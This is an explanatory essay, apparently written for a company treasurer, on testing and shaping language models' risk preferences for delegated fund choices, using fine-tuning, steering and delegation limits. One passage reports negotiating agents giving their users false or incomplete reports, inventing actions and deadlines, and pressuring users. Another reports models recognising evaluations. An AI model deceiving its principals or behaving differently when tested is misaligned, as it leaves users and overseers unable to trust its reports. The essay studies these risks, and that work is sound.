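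This shift is not necessarily inconsistent. Many people would share a windfall with a stranger but give no discount to a bank, because the two situations call for different behaviour even when the payoffs match. The treasurer can therefore infer little about how the model will negotiate with a supplier from a test of how it divides a bonus pool.

Descriptions of a person had a smaller effect. Cook and colleagues told the models to answer as one of 60 invented people, with details such as age, job and home town. These identities explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most about 6% for any other model. Most models kept offering close to half and gave reasons that suited the character.

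Framing also changed how patient the models appeared in the job-search task. A discount factor gives the value of the next period's income relative to today's, so a patient chooser has a factor near 1. Mistral Small 3.1's estimated factor was about 0.18 when the task concerned selling a financial asset and 0.64 when it concerned job offers. Phi 4's estimate moved in the opposite direction, from 0.58 for the asset to 0.20 for job offers.

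### Could the risk test have predicted this?

The risk test alone could not have predicted any of these offers. The dictator game involves no risk, and the formula for V has no term for anyone else's money, so two models with the same β could make different offers, one giving nothing and the other giving half.

Risk aversion and generosity could still be statistically linked, since training that makes a model cautious could also make it generous. But *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were less risk-averse than people, although GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did in the dictator game. Generosity also did not predict how a model responded to offers. When the GPT model could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, it accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations.

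Tests aimed at the right preference can also fail to predict a model's choices in other decisions. Abels and colleagues found that 15 separate tests of models' goals did not consistently predict how the models played three games. Estimates from one of the games were better predictors, retaining some of their predictive value in the other two.

Unlike the separate tests, the games put several goals at stake in each choice and include a partner who may respond. The treasurer should therefore test the model on decisions structured like the real one. If it will divide bonuses, she can make up ten small bonus pools with different claims on them, such as seniority, hours worked and results, and compare the model's divisions with her own.

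### A user who takes part

The principal's tests so far give the model a written instruction and let it decide without her. In actual use, she might answer its questions and approve its decisions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how this involvement changes negotiations between two AI agents.

They ran seven games, including the sale of a used car and the division of $100, with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The same model negotiated for both sides. In one condition, each agent had its user's preferences in its prompt but no user to consult. In the other, one agent had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who briefed it, answered its questions privately and had to approve the deal. They ran each combination of game, model and condition 100 times, for a total of 11,200 negotiations.

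In two further conditions, the user was less involved. In one, the user replied to everything with a fixed message such as "I'll leave it to you". In the other, the user gave a proper briefing at the start and was passive afterwards. A separate model checked the transcripts for misconduct, such as false reports, invented actions and made-up deadlines.

| User | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
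|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Briefing only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full part | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The higher payout depended on the user's contributions, since it disappeared when the user was passive. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and close to zero in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7% on average, which could be due to chance.

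Misconduct rose even with a passive user. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because an agent can mislead its user only if it has one. A fairer comparison counts only misconduct towards the other side, which the passive user raised by about one percentage point. Longer negotiations give an agent more chances to misbehave, but they explained only about a third of the increase with a fully active user. Misconduct was not measurably linked to payout, so the treasurer could not detect it by looking at the deals.

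Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. False or incomplete reports about the negotiation were the most common problem.

With a fully active user, agents also told the other side that a flexible wish was a fixed demand in 17% of runs, compared with 3% without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent called it non-negotiable. If the treasurer tells her agent that she would like a fee below 0.5%, it might reject a good fund that charges 0.6%.

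These users were simulated, and real people may affect agents differently. The study also covers only negotiation, so it does not show whether a user's presence would change β. But it gives the treasurer a good reason to test the model with the amount of contact she plans to have.

Recent models also show signs of recognising tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one reason to read its safety results cautiously. Four hundred nearly identical pairs of funds look like a test, so the treasurer can place some of her pairs among ordinary requests, with real fund names and documents, and check whether the model makes the same choices there.

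### A retest plan

The treasurer starts with the prompt her software will send, including its standing instructions, the format of the fund data and any tools the model can use. She sets the reasoning level, runs her menus in both orders and estimates β. This estimate matters most because it comes from the conditions closest to the real job.

She then runs the same menus with other wordings that should make no difference. If the original uses sentences, at least one new version should present the figures as a list or table. She can ask a colleague to write some of the versions, since her own are likely to resemble each other.

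For a fixed number of answers, spreading them over more wordings is usually better than repeating one. If s is the sampling error from all the answers together and w the standard deviation between wordings, the error in the average β over n wordings is roughly

√(w²/n + s²)

For Llama 3.1 8B, w is 0.0045 and s is about 0.0004, so for the same total number of answers, the error is about 0.0045 with one wording and 0.0015 with ten. The average over wordings is useful while the principal is still choosing a prompt. Once she has settled on one, the estimate from that prompt alone is the better guide.

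She should report the range of the estimates as well as the figure for her real prompt. A new wording could still give an estimate outside the range of the n wordings tested. If it is as likely as each of them to give the highest or lowest estimate, it will fall outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 50% after three wordings and 18% after ten.

Next, she reruns a smaller set of menus, changing the conditions that will vary in use, such as whether she answers the model's questions. She writes a separate test for each other kind of decision she wants to delegate and keeps the results separate, because averaging a β for funds with a preference for even splits would produce a number that measures neither.

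To use a range, the principal compares it with the threshold of each menu she might face. The three wordings give these predictions for the two models that moved least and most:

| Menu | Threshold for β | Gemma 4, 0.0044 to 0.0050 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0002 to 0.0091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 20) over (5, 10) | 0.0167 | Riskier fund | Riskier fund |
| (12, 35) over (6, 20) | 0.0064 | Riskier fund | Depends on the wording |
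| (10, 34) over (6, 20) | 0.0049 | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| (10, 40) over (6, 20) | 0.0032 | Safer fund | Depends on the wording |

Where the prediction depends on the wording, she should test that exact menu with her real prompt or make the choice herself. The range for Llama 3.1 8B is very wide, but she can still answer her original question about the reserve, because the model favours Fund B under all three wordings and she would have chosen Fund A.

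## Changing the model's preference and testing it again

Under the fitted formula, every model Buchanan and Foster tested favours Fund B, but the treasurer would choose Fund A. She can try to change the model's choice by writing a fuller instruction, showing it some of her own choices, adjusting its internal activity while it reads the question, or fine-tuning it.

| Method | Access she needs | How long the effect lasts | How she can check it |
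|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Any model | While the instruction is in the prompt | Run her menus with and without it |
| Examples of her choices | Any model | While the examples are in the prompt | Compare the model's choices with answers she held back |
| Adjusted internal activity | Published weights, and software that can alter the computation | While the software makes the adjustment | Run her menus at several strengths, including zero |
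| Fine-tuning | Published weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Run menus from outside the training data, then other wordings and decisions |

She should start with an instruction, because it takes little effort and her board can read it. A precise one, such as the 12% cap on standard deviation, may be enough for the reserve. A general description of the chooser is less dependable. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, or that it balanced self-interest with moral concern, but gave it no formula or weights. Its average behaviour in economic games changed but still fell short of what they wanted. They argue that a prompt that works in one game may fail in another, because the relevant considerations differ.

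Switching to another model can change the default as much as training does. Lu and colleagues used a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. GPT-4o cooperated as the first mover 97% of the time. With the same prompts and no fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never did.

### Adjusting internal activity

Cook and colleagues applied activation steering, the method from Kocielnik and colleagues' gambling experiments, to economic decisions. For decisions about dividing money, they built the control vector, the pattern added to the model's activations, from pairs of prompts that described the same currency trade and differed in only a few words. One prompt began "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "You are a fair and equitable agent".

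The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for each of the two prompts and subtracted one record from the other. Because the prompts were otherwise identical, the difference should capture the contrast between self-interest and fairness. When the model answers a new question, the software multiplies this difference by a chosen strength and adds it at each step of the computation.

Cook and colleagues collected about 100 answers at each strength of the steering vector. In the dictator game, positive strengths moved offers towards zero and negative strengths moved them towards half, even though the vector came from a different story. Gemma 3 made more equal offers only at extreme strengths and otherwise always offered nothing.

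The method was less reliable in the job-search task. A vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's estimated patience over a wide range but left Gemma 3's unchanged at every strength. Cook and colleagues suspect that some preferences are spread too widely through a model for one vector to capture.

A vector can also affect choices that seem unrelated to what it represents. In *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2025) altered a model's dictator-game choices with vectors for changes in features, such as from "male" to "female".

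A treasurer using an open model could apply the vector at several strengths, estimate β at each, and keep the strength that brings β closest to her target. She should build the vector from both cautious choices and descriptions of a cautious investor, because vectors built from descriptions alone never clearly changed how the models gambled in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments.

### Fine-tuning towards a utility function

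Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new preference does not depend on text in the prompt. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose original β was 0.0091. They trained one version towards a β of 0.0001, at which a model is almost indifferent to risk, and another towards 0.0045. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The principal's utility function supplies a target for every menu. If β* is the risk aversion she wants, the riskier fund's logit should exceed the safer fund's by

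target gap = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)

For the treasurer's β* of 0.02 and a κ of 1, the target for Fund B over Fund A is

7 − 0.02 × 419 = −1.38

At a temperature of 1, a model with this gap picks Fund A 80% of the time. The fitted formula for the original Llama gives a gap of +0.12, so it picks Fund A only 47% of the time. It misses the target by 1.50, which gives a squared miss of 2.25. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average squared miss over thousands of menus. In practice, Buchanan and Foster let the penalty grow only in proportion to the miss once it exceeds one logit, so that a few menus with very large misses don't dominate the training.

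A model could come close to these targets and still favour whichever fund is listed first. Buchanan and Foster therefore add penalties for the failures that their consistency tests measure. The gap between the two letters should be zero when both describe the same fund. When two different funds swap places, the gaps between the first and second slots before and after the swap should add up to zero. In the earlier example of Fund X and Fund Y, those gaps were 1.9 and 0.9, which add up to 2.8, so training would push them towards equal and opposite values.

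Another penalty applies when the menu includes a third fund that is worse than the other two. Training presents the three funds in all six orders and penalises any change in the logit gap between the better two. To discourage cycles, training also requires gaps to be additive. If Fund P leads Fund Q by 2 logits and Fund Q leads Fund R by 1, Fund P should lead Fund R by 3.

Training took less than an hour for the 0.0045 version and about two and a half hours for the other. But the treasurer could not reuse all the same training data for her β of 0.02, because it included funds with expected returns of up to 26%. At that β, the formula scores a 26% return slightly below a 25% return with the same standard deviation. Training on such pairs would teach the model to choose a dominated fund, so she would have to leave them out.

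### Results on unseen menus

Buchanan and Foster tested both versions on menus they had not used in training. The last row of the table gives the fitted formula's prediction at a temperature of 1.

| | Original model | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error of β | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |
| κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
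| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Share choosing (10, 40) over (6, 20) | 43% | 98% | 22% |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall outside when the intervals are calculated from their figures. Extending about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate gives an interval of 0.000081 to 0.000093 for the first version and 0.004527 to 0.004593 for the second. The estimates miss their targets by 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

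The gaps between the tuned models and their targets hardly matter for an investor. Suppose she holds a fund with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation, and is considering one with a 35% standard deviation. At the target β of 0.0045, the riskier fund would need to return 10.00%. The required return is 10.06% for the tuned model, compared with 15.3% for the original. For the other tuned version, it is 6.07%, compared with 6.08% at the target.

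The treasurer's target is much less precise than this. Her answers to the two risk pairs placed her β between about 0.017 and 0.029. At the lower end, she would accept Fund B's standard deviation for a return of about 12%, while at the upper end the formula implies that no return would be high enough. She would gain more by answering more pairs than by training the model more exactly.

Training also made the model far more decisive. κ rose about 26-fold in the version with the lower target and 19-fold in the other. If the principal sets the wrong target, a more decisive model will follow it more consistently than the original would have.

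The main side effects appeared in the 0.0045 version. Five of the 120 sets of three funds that Buchanan and Foster scored for transitivity produced a cycle, and the independence score fell from 0.920 to 0.800. That drop partly reflects the higher κ. Dividing by κ as before shows that a bad third fund can reverse this version's ranking of two funds only if their utilities differ by less than about 0.6, compared with 4.2 for the original model. The cycles are harder to discount, and the treasurer should check whether they involve funds that she values very differently.

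An accurate β did not guarantee consistent choices. A model trained with an earlier objective also reached a β of 0.0001, and the formula explained more than 99.9% of the variation in its logit gaps, but the model scored only 0.606 for reflexivity and 0.355 for independence. When the target β was 0.0045, the fuller set of penalties raised independence from 0.587 to 0.800 but lowered transitivity from 0.999 to 0.958.

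The scores for the 0.0001 version may slightly overstate its performance. Buchanan and Foster chose it from three versions with different values of κ because it had the best independence and continuity scores, then reported those same scores as its results.

### What the experiment leaves untested

Each unseen menu gave the model a new pair of portfolios to choose between, described, as in training, by their expected returns and standard deviations. The expected returns ran from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%, within the training ranges of 2% to 26% and 10% to 80%.

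Buchanan and Foster tested other prompt wordings and reasoning before the answer only on untuned models. This omission is important for Llama 3.1 8B, whose β varied 60-fold across three wordings. Fine-tuning may have removed that instability, or it may have taught the model a rule that works only with one prompt. They also did not test the tuned models on other kinds of decisions, such as dividing a bonus pool.

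If the treasurer knows her β and has both figures for every fund, she can use a spreadsheet to calculate V and make the choice. A tuned language model would be more useful when the information is in long documents, or when the funds also differ in fees and withdrawal notice. The experiment does not show whether the trained preference would hold in those conditions.

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that a trained preference can carry over to new decisions. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on reasoned solutions to simple economic games. The solutions for the first version maximised the player's own payoff, while those for the second also gave weight to what the player would earn if everyone followed the same strategy, an idea based on Kant's moral philosophy.

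They then had the models set prices for two competing firms. The benchmark was the Nash price, at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own price.

| Model | Prompt that encouraged collusion | Prompt that stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Somewhat above the Nash price |
| Self-interested version | Above the Nash price, but below the original model | At the Nash price |
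| Moral version | Above the Nash price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

The preferences also affected answers about self-driving cars. Both tuned versions favoured cars that would save the most lives. But the self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the moral version's answers showed no change.

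Training on games therefore changed choices in quite different settings. Changing the prompt still changed the prices set by both tuned versions, though less than it changed the original's, so a principal still needs to test other wordings after fine-tuning. The moral version would also be a poor choice for a firm that wants profit, since it set prices below the Nash price, so a principal should judge a trained preference by the choices it produces rather than by its name.

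### Training a model to be consistent

A developer could also train a model to avoid contradictions without specifying what it should prefer. Andrews proposes a penalty of 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index. In the earlier example with two budgets, the index was 0.8, so the penalty would be 0.2. The developer can calculate the penalty from the model's choices alone, without correct answers from a person. Andrews also suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that training penalises contradictions between wordings. He has not tested the proposal on a model.

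Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that such a penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone would have to choose its weight, and that the index depends heavily on how the test is designed. They instead used consistent examples to train Amazon's Chronos-2, which forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model.

Aguiar and Kashaev simulated 50,000 consumers, each facing 50 budgets. For each budget, software drew a random basket and kept it only if it did not violate GARP, the consistency condition for budget choices. They then used the trained model to predict up to 15 further choices by each of 154 real people, based on that person's first 35. Training reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over longer horizons, although only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP.

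This shows that training on consistent examples can improve forecasts of what people buy, but not that it would give a language model the preference its principal wants, because the simulated consumers had only consistency in common and their preferences varied.

The two-budget example shows why consistency is not enough. The model bought 40 of G and 80 of H under Budget 1, then 100 of G under Budget 2, and only H pays out in a bad year. Training could remove the contradiction by changing either purchase:

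| Change | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Penalty | Payout in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the first purchase | 200 of G | 100 of G | 0 | $0 under either budget |
| Change the second purchase | 40 of G and 80 of H | 40 of G and 120 of H | 0 | $80 or $120 |

Both results are perfectly consistent, but a treasurer who must pay salaries in a bad year could accept only the second. The penalty calculation does not include the salaries, so it cannot favour that result. She has to supply that information through her target utility or her reviewed choices.

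### Testing the changed model

After any of these changes, the treasurer should run the same menus on the original and the changed model. If she compares several instructions, vector strengths or tuned versions, she needs one set of menus for choosing between them and another that she uses only once, on the version she chooses. Otherwise she may pick a version that did well on her test by chance.

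She should also include tasks that the change should not affect. A model trained to avoid risk should still reject dominated funds, respect her limit on withdrawal notice and summarise a fund's documents accurately. Lu and colleagues also tested for bias, false statements, unnecessary refusals and resistance to prompts designed to get around safety rules, because training on economic choices might affect those too.

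The last test should use the kind of decision the model will make. The gap Abels and colleagues found between models' answers and their play was especially wide for Muse and Qwen in a game about contributing to a shared fund. Both models' answers implied a fairly balanced division, but in play they earned much more for themselves and left their partners with little. A tuned model could likewise match the treasurer on every pair of funds and still place orders she would reject. Before she relies on the new β, she should have the model prepare some small orders from real fund documents and compare them with her own.

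## Limiting the model's discretion and checking its choices in use

An untested fund or a reworded prompt can lead the model to make a choice the treasurer would not have made, however well she tests or tunes it. She can reduce the harm by limiting which choices the model may make alone. *Friend or Foe* (2025) similarly distinguishes tests for detecting a misaligned AI from limits on the harm it could do.

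### What a mismatch costs

Suppose the company also has an equipment fund that it won't spend for ten years. The treasurer accepts more risk with this money than with the reserve, so her β for it is 0.008. The model's β is 0.0045, Buchanan and Foster's estimate for Gemma 4. The money is invested in a fund with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation, and the model may move it to one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation.

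| | β | Utility of (6, 20) | Utility of (12, 35) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 0.008 | 2.51 | 1.05 | Stay |
| Model | 0.0045 | 4.04 | 5.84 | Move |

The model moves the money, and she loses 1.46 points of utility. By her formula, the original fund is worth the same to her as a guaranteed return of 2.6%, and the new one a guaranteed 1.1%. On $1 million, the mismatch costs her the equivalent of about $15,000 a year.

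When the principal and the model disagree on a menu, her loss is the extra risk term multiplied by the distance between her β and the menu's threshold. Here the loss is 933 × (0.008 − 0.00643), or 1.46. They disagree only if the threshold lies between their two values of β, so she loses nothing from the mismatch on other menus.

| Menu | Threshold | Treasurer | Model | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
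| (12, 20) over (5, 10) | 0.0167 | Riskier fund | Riskier fund | 0 |
| (18, 35) over (6, 20) | 0.0108 | Riskier fund | Riskier fund | 0 |
| (12, 35) over (6, 20) | 0.0064 | Safer fund | Riskier fund | 1.46 |
| (10, 34) over (6, 20) | 0.0049 | Safer fund | Riskier fund | 2.56 |
| (10, 40) over (6, 20) | 0.0032 | Safer fund | Safer fund | 0 |

The treasurer can therefore let the model decide most menus and refer to her only those with thresholds between 0.0045 and 0.008. Her software can calculate each threshold from the funds' figures, so she doesn't have to rely on the model to recognise a difficult case.

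The principal should widen the range of thresholds to allow for error in the estimates of both the model's β and her own. Gemma 4's β ranged from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings. If the principal's own answers place her β between 0.007 and 0.009, she should see every menu with a threshold between 0.0044 and 0.009.

This rule also assumes that the model reliably picks the fund it ranks higher. Llama 3.1 8B has a β of 0.0091, which is closer to hers than Gemma 4's is, and like her, it ranks (18, 35) above (6, 20). But its κ is so low that the fitted formula predicts it would pick (18, 35) only 52% of the time at a temperature of 1. She would lose 3.10 points of utility in the other 48% of cases. When κ is this low, she needs a temperature near zero or a much wider range.

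### Delegation sets and threshold rules

*Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), credits Bengt Holmström with introducing delegation sets in the late 1970s. A delegation set lists the actions that a principal permits an agent to choose alone. The agent then observes circumstances that the principal can't see and picks the permitted action he likes best. The principal does not pay him according to the result, so the theory suits language models well.

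Holmström worked out when the best delegation set is a single interval, such as every amount up to a limit. A treasurer might set such a limit by barring funds with a standard deviation above 30%. That would stop the model from moving the equipment fund to (12, 35) but also bar (18, 35), which she prefers to the present fund by 3.10 points.

| Rule | If the riskier fund is (12, 35) | If the riskier fund is (18, 35) |
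|---|---|---|
| No limit | She loses 1.46 | No loss |
| Standard deviation of at most 30% | No loss | She loses 3.10 |
| Refer back thresholds between 0.0045 and 0.008 | She decides | No loss |
| Standard deviation of 35% only with a return of at least 13.9% | No loss | No loss |

If these were the only two menus, the 30% cap would be better than no limit only if (12, 35) came up more than 68% of the time. The last rule works on both menus because it follows her own indifference curve, so it is only as accurate as her estimate of her β.

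In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study simple limits of this kind. In their model, each option has a value that the principal and agent share but only the agent can see. The principal knows the agent's bias for or against each option. For example, a machine operator knows which machine works best but ignores the price because the firm pays it. A threshold rule permits every option whose bias is below some limit, which in this example is a budget.

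They prove that if the options' values are independent, the best threshold rule gives the principal at least a third of the expected value she would get from the best list. Finding the best list can take an impractical amount of computation, but she can easily check every threshold. The guarantee is weaker when the options' values are correlated, as many funds' values are.

The same reasoning explains why the treasurer's cap is so crude. The model's utility for a fund exceeds hers by 0.0035 times the fund's risk term, so a threshold rule caps the risk term. That term is 1,549 for (18, 35), which she wants, and 1,369 for (12, 35), which she dislikes, so any cap low enough to exclude the second fund also excludes the first.

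### How much discretion to give

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) calculate the best cap for an AI agent with a known bias. Their example can be applied to a repair budget. Suppose the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100,000. The model can identify the right amount, but its preferred amount is always $20,000 higher. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

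The best cap is $80,000. With that cap, the model hits the limit whenever the right amount is above $60,000. The right amount in those cases averages $80,000, so no other single figure would do better. In general, the best cap is $100,000 minus the model's bias:

| Model's bias | Best cap | Typical error without a cap | Typical error with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |
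| $20,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $17,100 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $27,300 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $28,900 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. When the bias reaches $50,000, the model spends $50,000 every time, so it has no discretion left.

The table illustrates a general result called the ally principle, under which a principal should give an agent more discretion the closer his preferences are to hers. Holmström found this for delegation sets. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) finds it for a principal who approves one of two projects, and whose best cutoff for approval falls as her payoffs and the agent's become more correlated. The principle has exceptions. For example, if only a limited number of circumstances can arise, a slightly larger bias may not shrink the best delegation set.

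To apply these results, the principal needs to know the direction and size of the agent's bias and how often each circumstance arises. A treasurer who is unsure of the bias should usually set a tighter cap than the average bias suggests, because her loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose the model is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of $40,000. The average bias of $20,000 suggests a cap of $80,000, but Bergemann and colleagues' formula for a common cap gives about $71,700.

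*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who doesn't know how likely each circumstance is and wants to limit her loss in the worst one. If she has to announce a fixed rule, she can do no better than to let the agent choose any amount in the range when his bias is at most half the range's width, and otherwise to fix the amount herself. Any fixed rule that lets the decision respond to circumstances exposes her to the full bias in at least one of them.

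She can do better by choosing the limits at random. In the repair example with a bias of $50,000, she could fix spending at $25,000 one time in three and otherwise let the model spend between $50,000 and $100,000. Her typical error in the worst circumstance would fall from $50,000 to about $43,300. The best rule of this kind always permits one low default amount, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes permits larger amounts. Because of the gap, an agent who wants slightly more than the default will keep to it unless the case for spending much more is strong.

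A board may not accept random limits. But He, Li and colleagues also show that a principal who knows only the largest possible bias can set the rule for that bias and still get the best guarantee. The treasurer can likewise set her referral range using the end of the model's β range that is farther from her own β.

### Trusting a model with one problem or with any problem

A mismatch in values may be worth accepting if the model knows more than the principal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision to delegate on how closely the agent's values match the principal's (alignment), how good its beliefs are (accuracy), and which options it can act on (reach).

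In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. The average is a loss of $12.50, so on her own she leaves it closed. Bob can look in another box to rule out one of the amounts that isn't in the first. But he values each amount by its square root, with a minus sign for losses, so the $400 loss counts as −20 and the $225 gain as 15.

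If Bob rules out the $400 loss, he opens the box, as Alice would. If he rules out the $25 gain, he values the remaining amounts at −20, 10 and 15, so he opens the box even though the average loss is $25. In the other cases he leaves it closed. Alice still gains about $22.90 on average by delegating to him, because his information is worth more to her than she loses from his misalignment. If he shared her values, she would gain about $29.20.

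Herrmann and colleagues go further and conclude that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges $50, but she would then lose about $27 on average. Their score counts every avoided loss as a gain, and it inflates those losses by subtracting the fee from the box's contents. The example supports delegation only if the fee is below about $22.90.

Their example of reach doesn't have this problem. Alice can use three boxes, and Bob can use those three plus two better ones. They have identical beliefs and values, but her average payoff is 0.67 and his is 1.90. Greater reach can also do harm. A model that searches the whole market may find a better fund than the treasurer would, or a far riskier one that she would never have considered.

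Trusting an agent with every possible decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a principal should delegate every decision only if she would agree with the agent's ranking of the options once she knew its beliefs and values. If they would disagree about even one pair, someone could offer a menu of only that pair, and she would regret delegating. For the treasurer, even a β of 0.0079 instead of 0.008 would cause a disagreement over some pair of funds.

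If she delegates only the choice among six approved funds, she can check all 15 pairs. A model with a β of 0.0045 is as good as a perfectly matched one if no pair has a threshold between 0.0045 and 0.008. She should repeat this check when someone adds a fund to the list or a fund's expected return changes.

The theorem assumes that the agent has definite beliefs and maximises expected utility. A model whose choice depends on the order in which the options are listed doesn't meet this condition, which is another reason to confine it to decisions the principal has tested.

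### Limits that reward inaccurate instructions

A limit can also change which instruction is best for the principal to write. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, studies people who describe what they want to an automated agent whose actions are subject to a guardrail. Dube defines three properties:

- A guardrail is binding if an honest instruction no longer leads to the best action that the agent could have taken for the principal.
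- It is truthful if no other instruction would serve her better than the honest one.
- It is capability-preserving if some instruction still leads to that best action.

Dube proves that no guardrail can have all three properties when there is a single best action. If the honest instruction doesn't lead to the best action but another instruction still does, the principal does better by giving an inaccurate instruction.

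The treasurer could run into this with her 30% cap. Suppose the model follows whatever β she states, the money is in (6, 20), and the alternatives are (12, 28) and (18, 35). At her true β of 0.008, the model picks (18, 35). If her software then blocks that choice and leaves the money where it is, she ends up with her least preferred fund. She would do better to state a β of 0.011, because the model would then pick (12, 28).

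| How the cap works | Stated β | Fund she gets | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.008 | (18, 35) | 5.61 |
| Software blocks the choice afterwards | 0.008 | (6, 20) | 2.51 |
| Software blocks the choice afterwards | 0.011 | (12, 28) | 4.58 |
| Model sees only the permitted funds | 0.008 | (12, 28) | 4.58 |

If someone later removes the cap, the model will still act on the false β of 0.011 and pick (12, 28) instead of (18, 35). She can avoid this by removing the forbidden funds from the menu before the model chooses. The cap still rules out the fund she wants most, but she can now give the model her true β and it will pick the best remaining fund for her.

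Dube tested the theorem on 25 models that bid for a client in simulated auctions. For an item worth 200 to the client, the best bid was 100. Dube's guardrail counted only 40% of any amount above 40, so a bid of 100 became 64. A client who claimed that the item was worth 380 would get a bid of 190, which the guardrail would reduce to 100. Clients benefited from exaggerating with all 25 models. A hard cap of 40 removed that incentive but reduced the client's expected gain by 16.2 units on average.

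Dube also gave five of the models a list of permitted bids. Four picked the best bid when the client was honest, while GPT-4o bid too high. The same five models did less well when Dube told them the guardrail's formula instead. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected. A treasurer should therefore give the model a list of permitted funds instead of a formula for working them out. Dube imposed the guardrail for the experiment, so the results do not show how often the safety limits built into commercial models have this effect.

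### Why investment results reveal so little

Once the model is in use, the treasurer may be tempted to judge it by how the investments perform. Suppose it moves the equipment fund to (12, 35). The new fund's mean return is 6 points higher than the old one's. If the two funds' returns are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly difference between them is

√(20² + 35²) = 40.3

After n years, the standard error of the average difference is 40.3/√n. To distinguish a 6-point difference from luck at the usual 95% level, she needs 6 to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

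n = (1.96 × 40.3 / 6)² ≈ 173

That is more than 170 years, and even then she would have only about an even chance of a clear result. She would need less time if the funds rose and fell together, but even with a correlation of 0.8 she would need about 54 years. Checking monthly instead of yearly does not help, because the precision of an average return depends on how many years the record covers.

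Even a clear result would not answer her question. She already knew that (12, 35) had the higher expected return, and she preferred (6, 20) because the extra return was too small for the extra risk. If returns follow a bell curve, the fund she didn't want will do better in about 56% of years, and in those years the results will seem to support the model's mistake.

The choice itself is much better evidence. With Gemma 4's estimated κ and a temperature of 1, a model with a β of 0.0045 picks (12, 35) over (6, 20) about 94% of the time, compared with about 10% for a model with the treasurer's β of 0.008. One such choice is therefore about nine times as likely if the model's β is 0.0045 rather than 0.008. Two such choices, which the treasurer can get in a minute, are more than 80 times as likely.

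She should still look at results, because they can reveal unexpected fees, failed orders and losses far outside the range that a fund's figures imply. But these are signs of faulty execution or false information, and she can't use them to measure the model's attitude to risk.

### People who did not notice a worse agent

People may not notice when an agent represents them badly. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade their belongings without consulting them during the negotiations. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market that counted.

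Anthropic also ran three other versions of the same market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

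Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the set of goods they ended up with under Opus higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku set higher. This difference could easily be due to chance.

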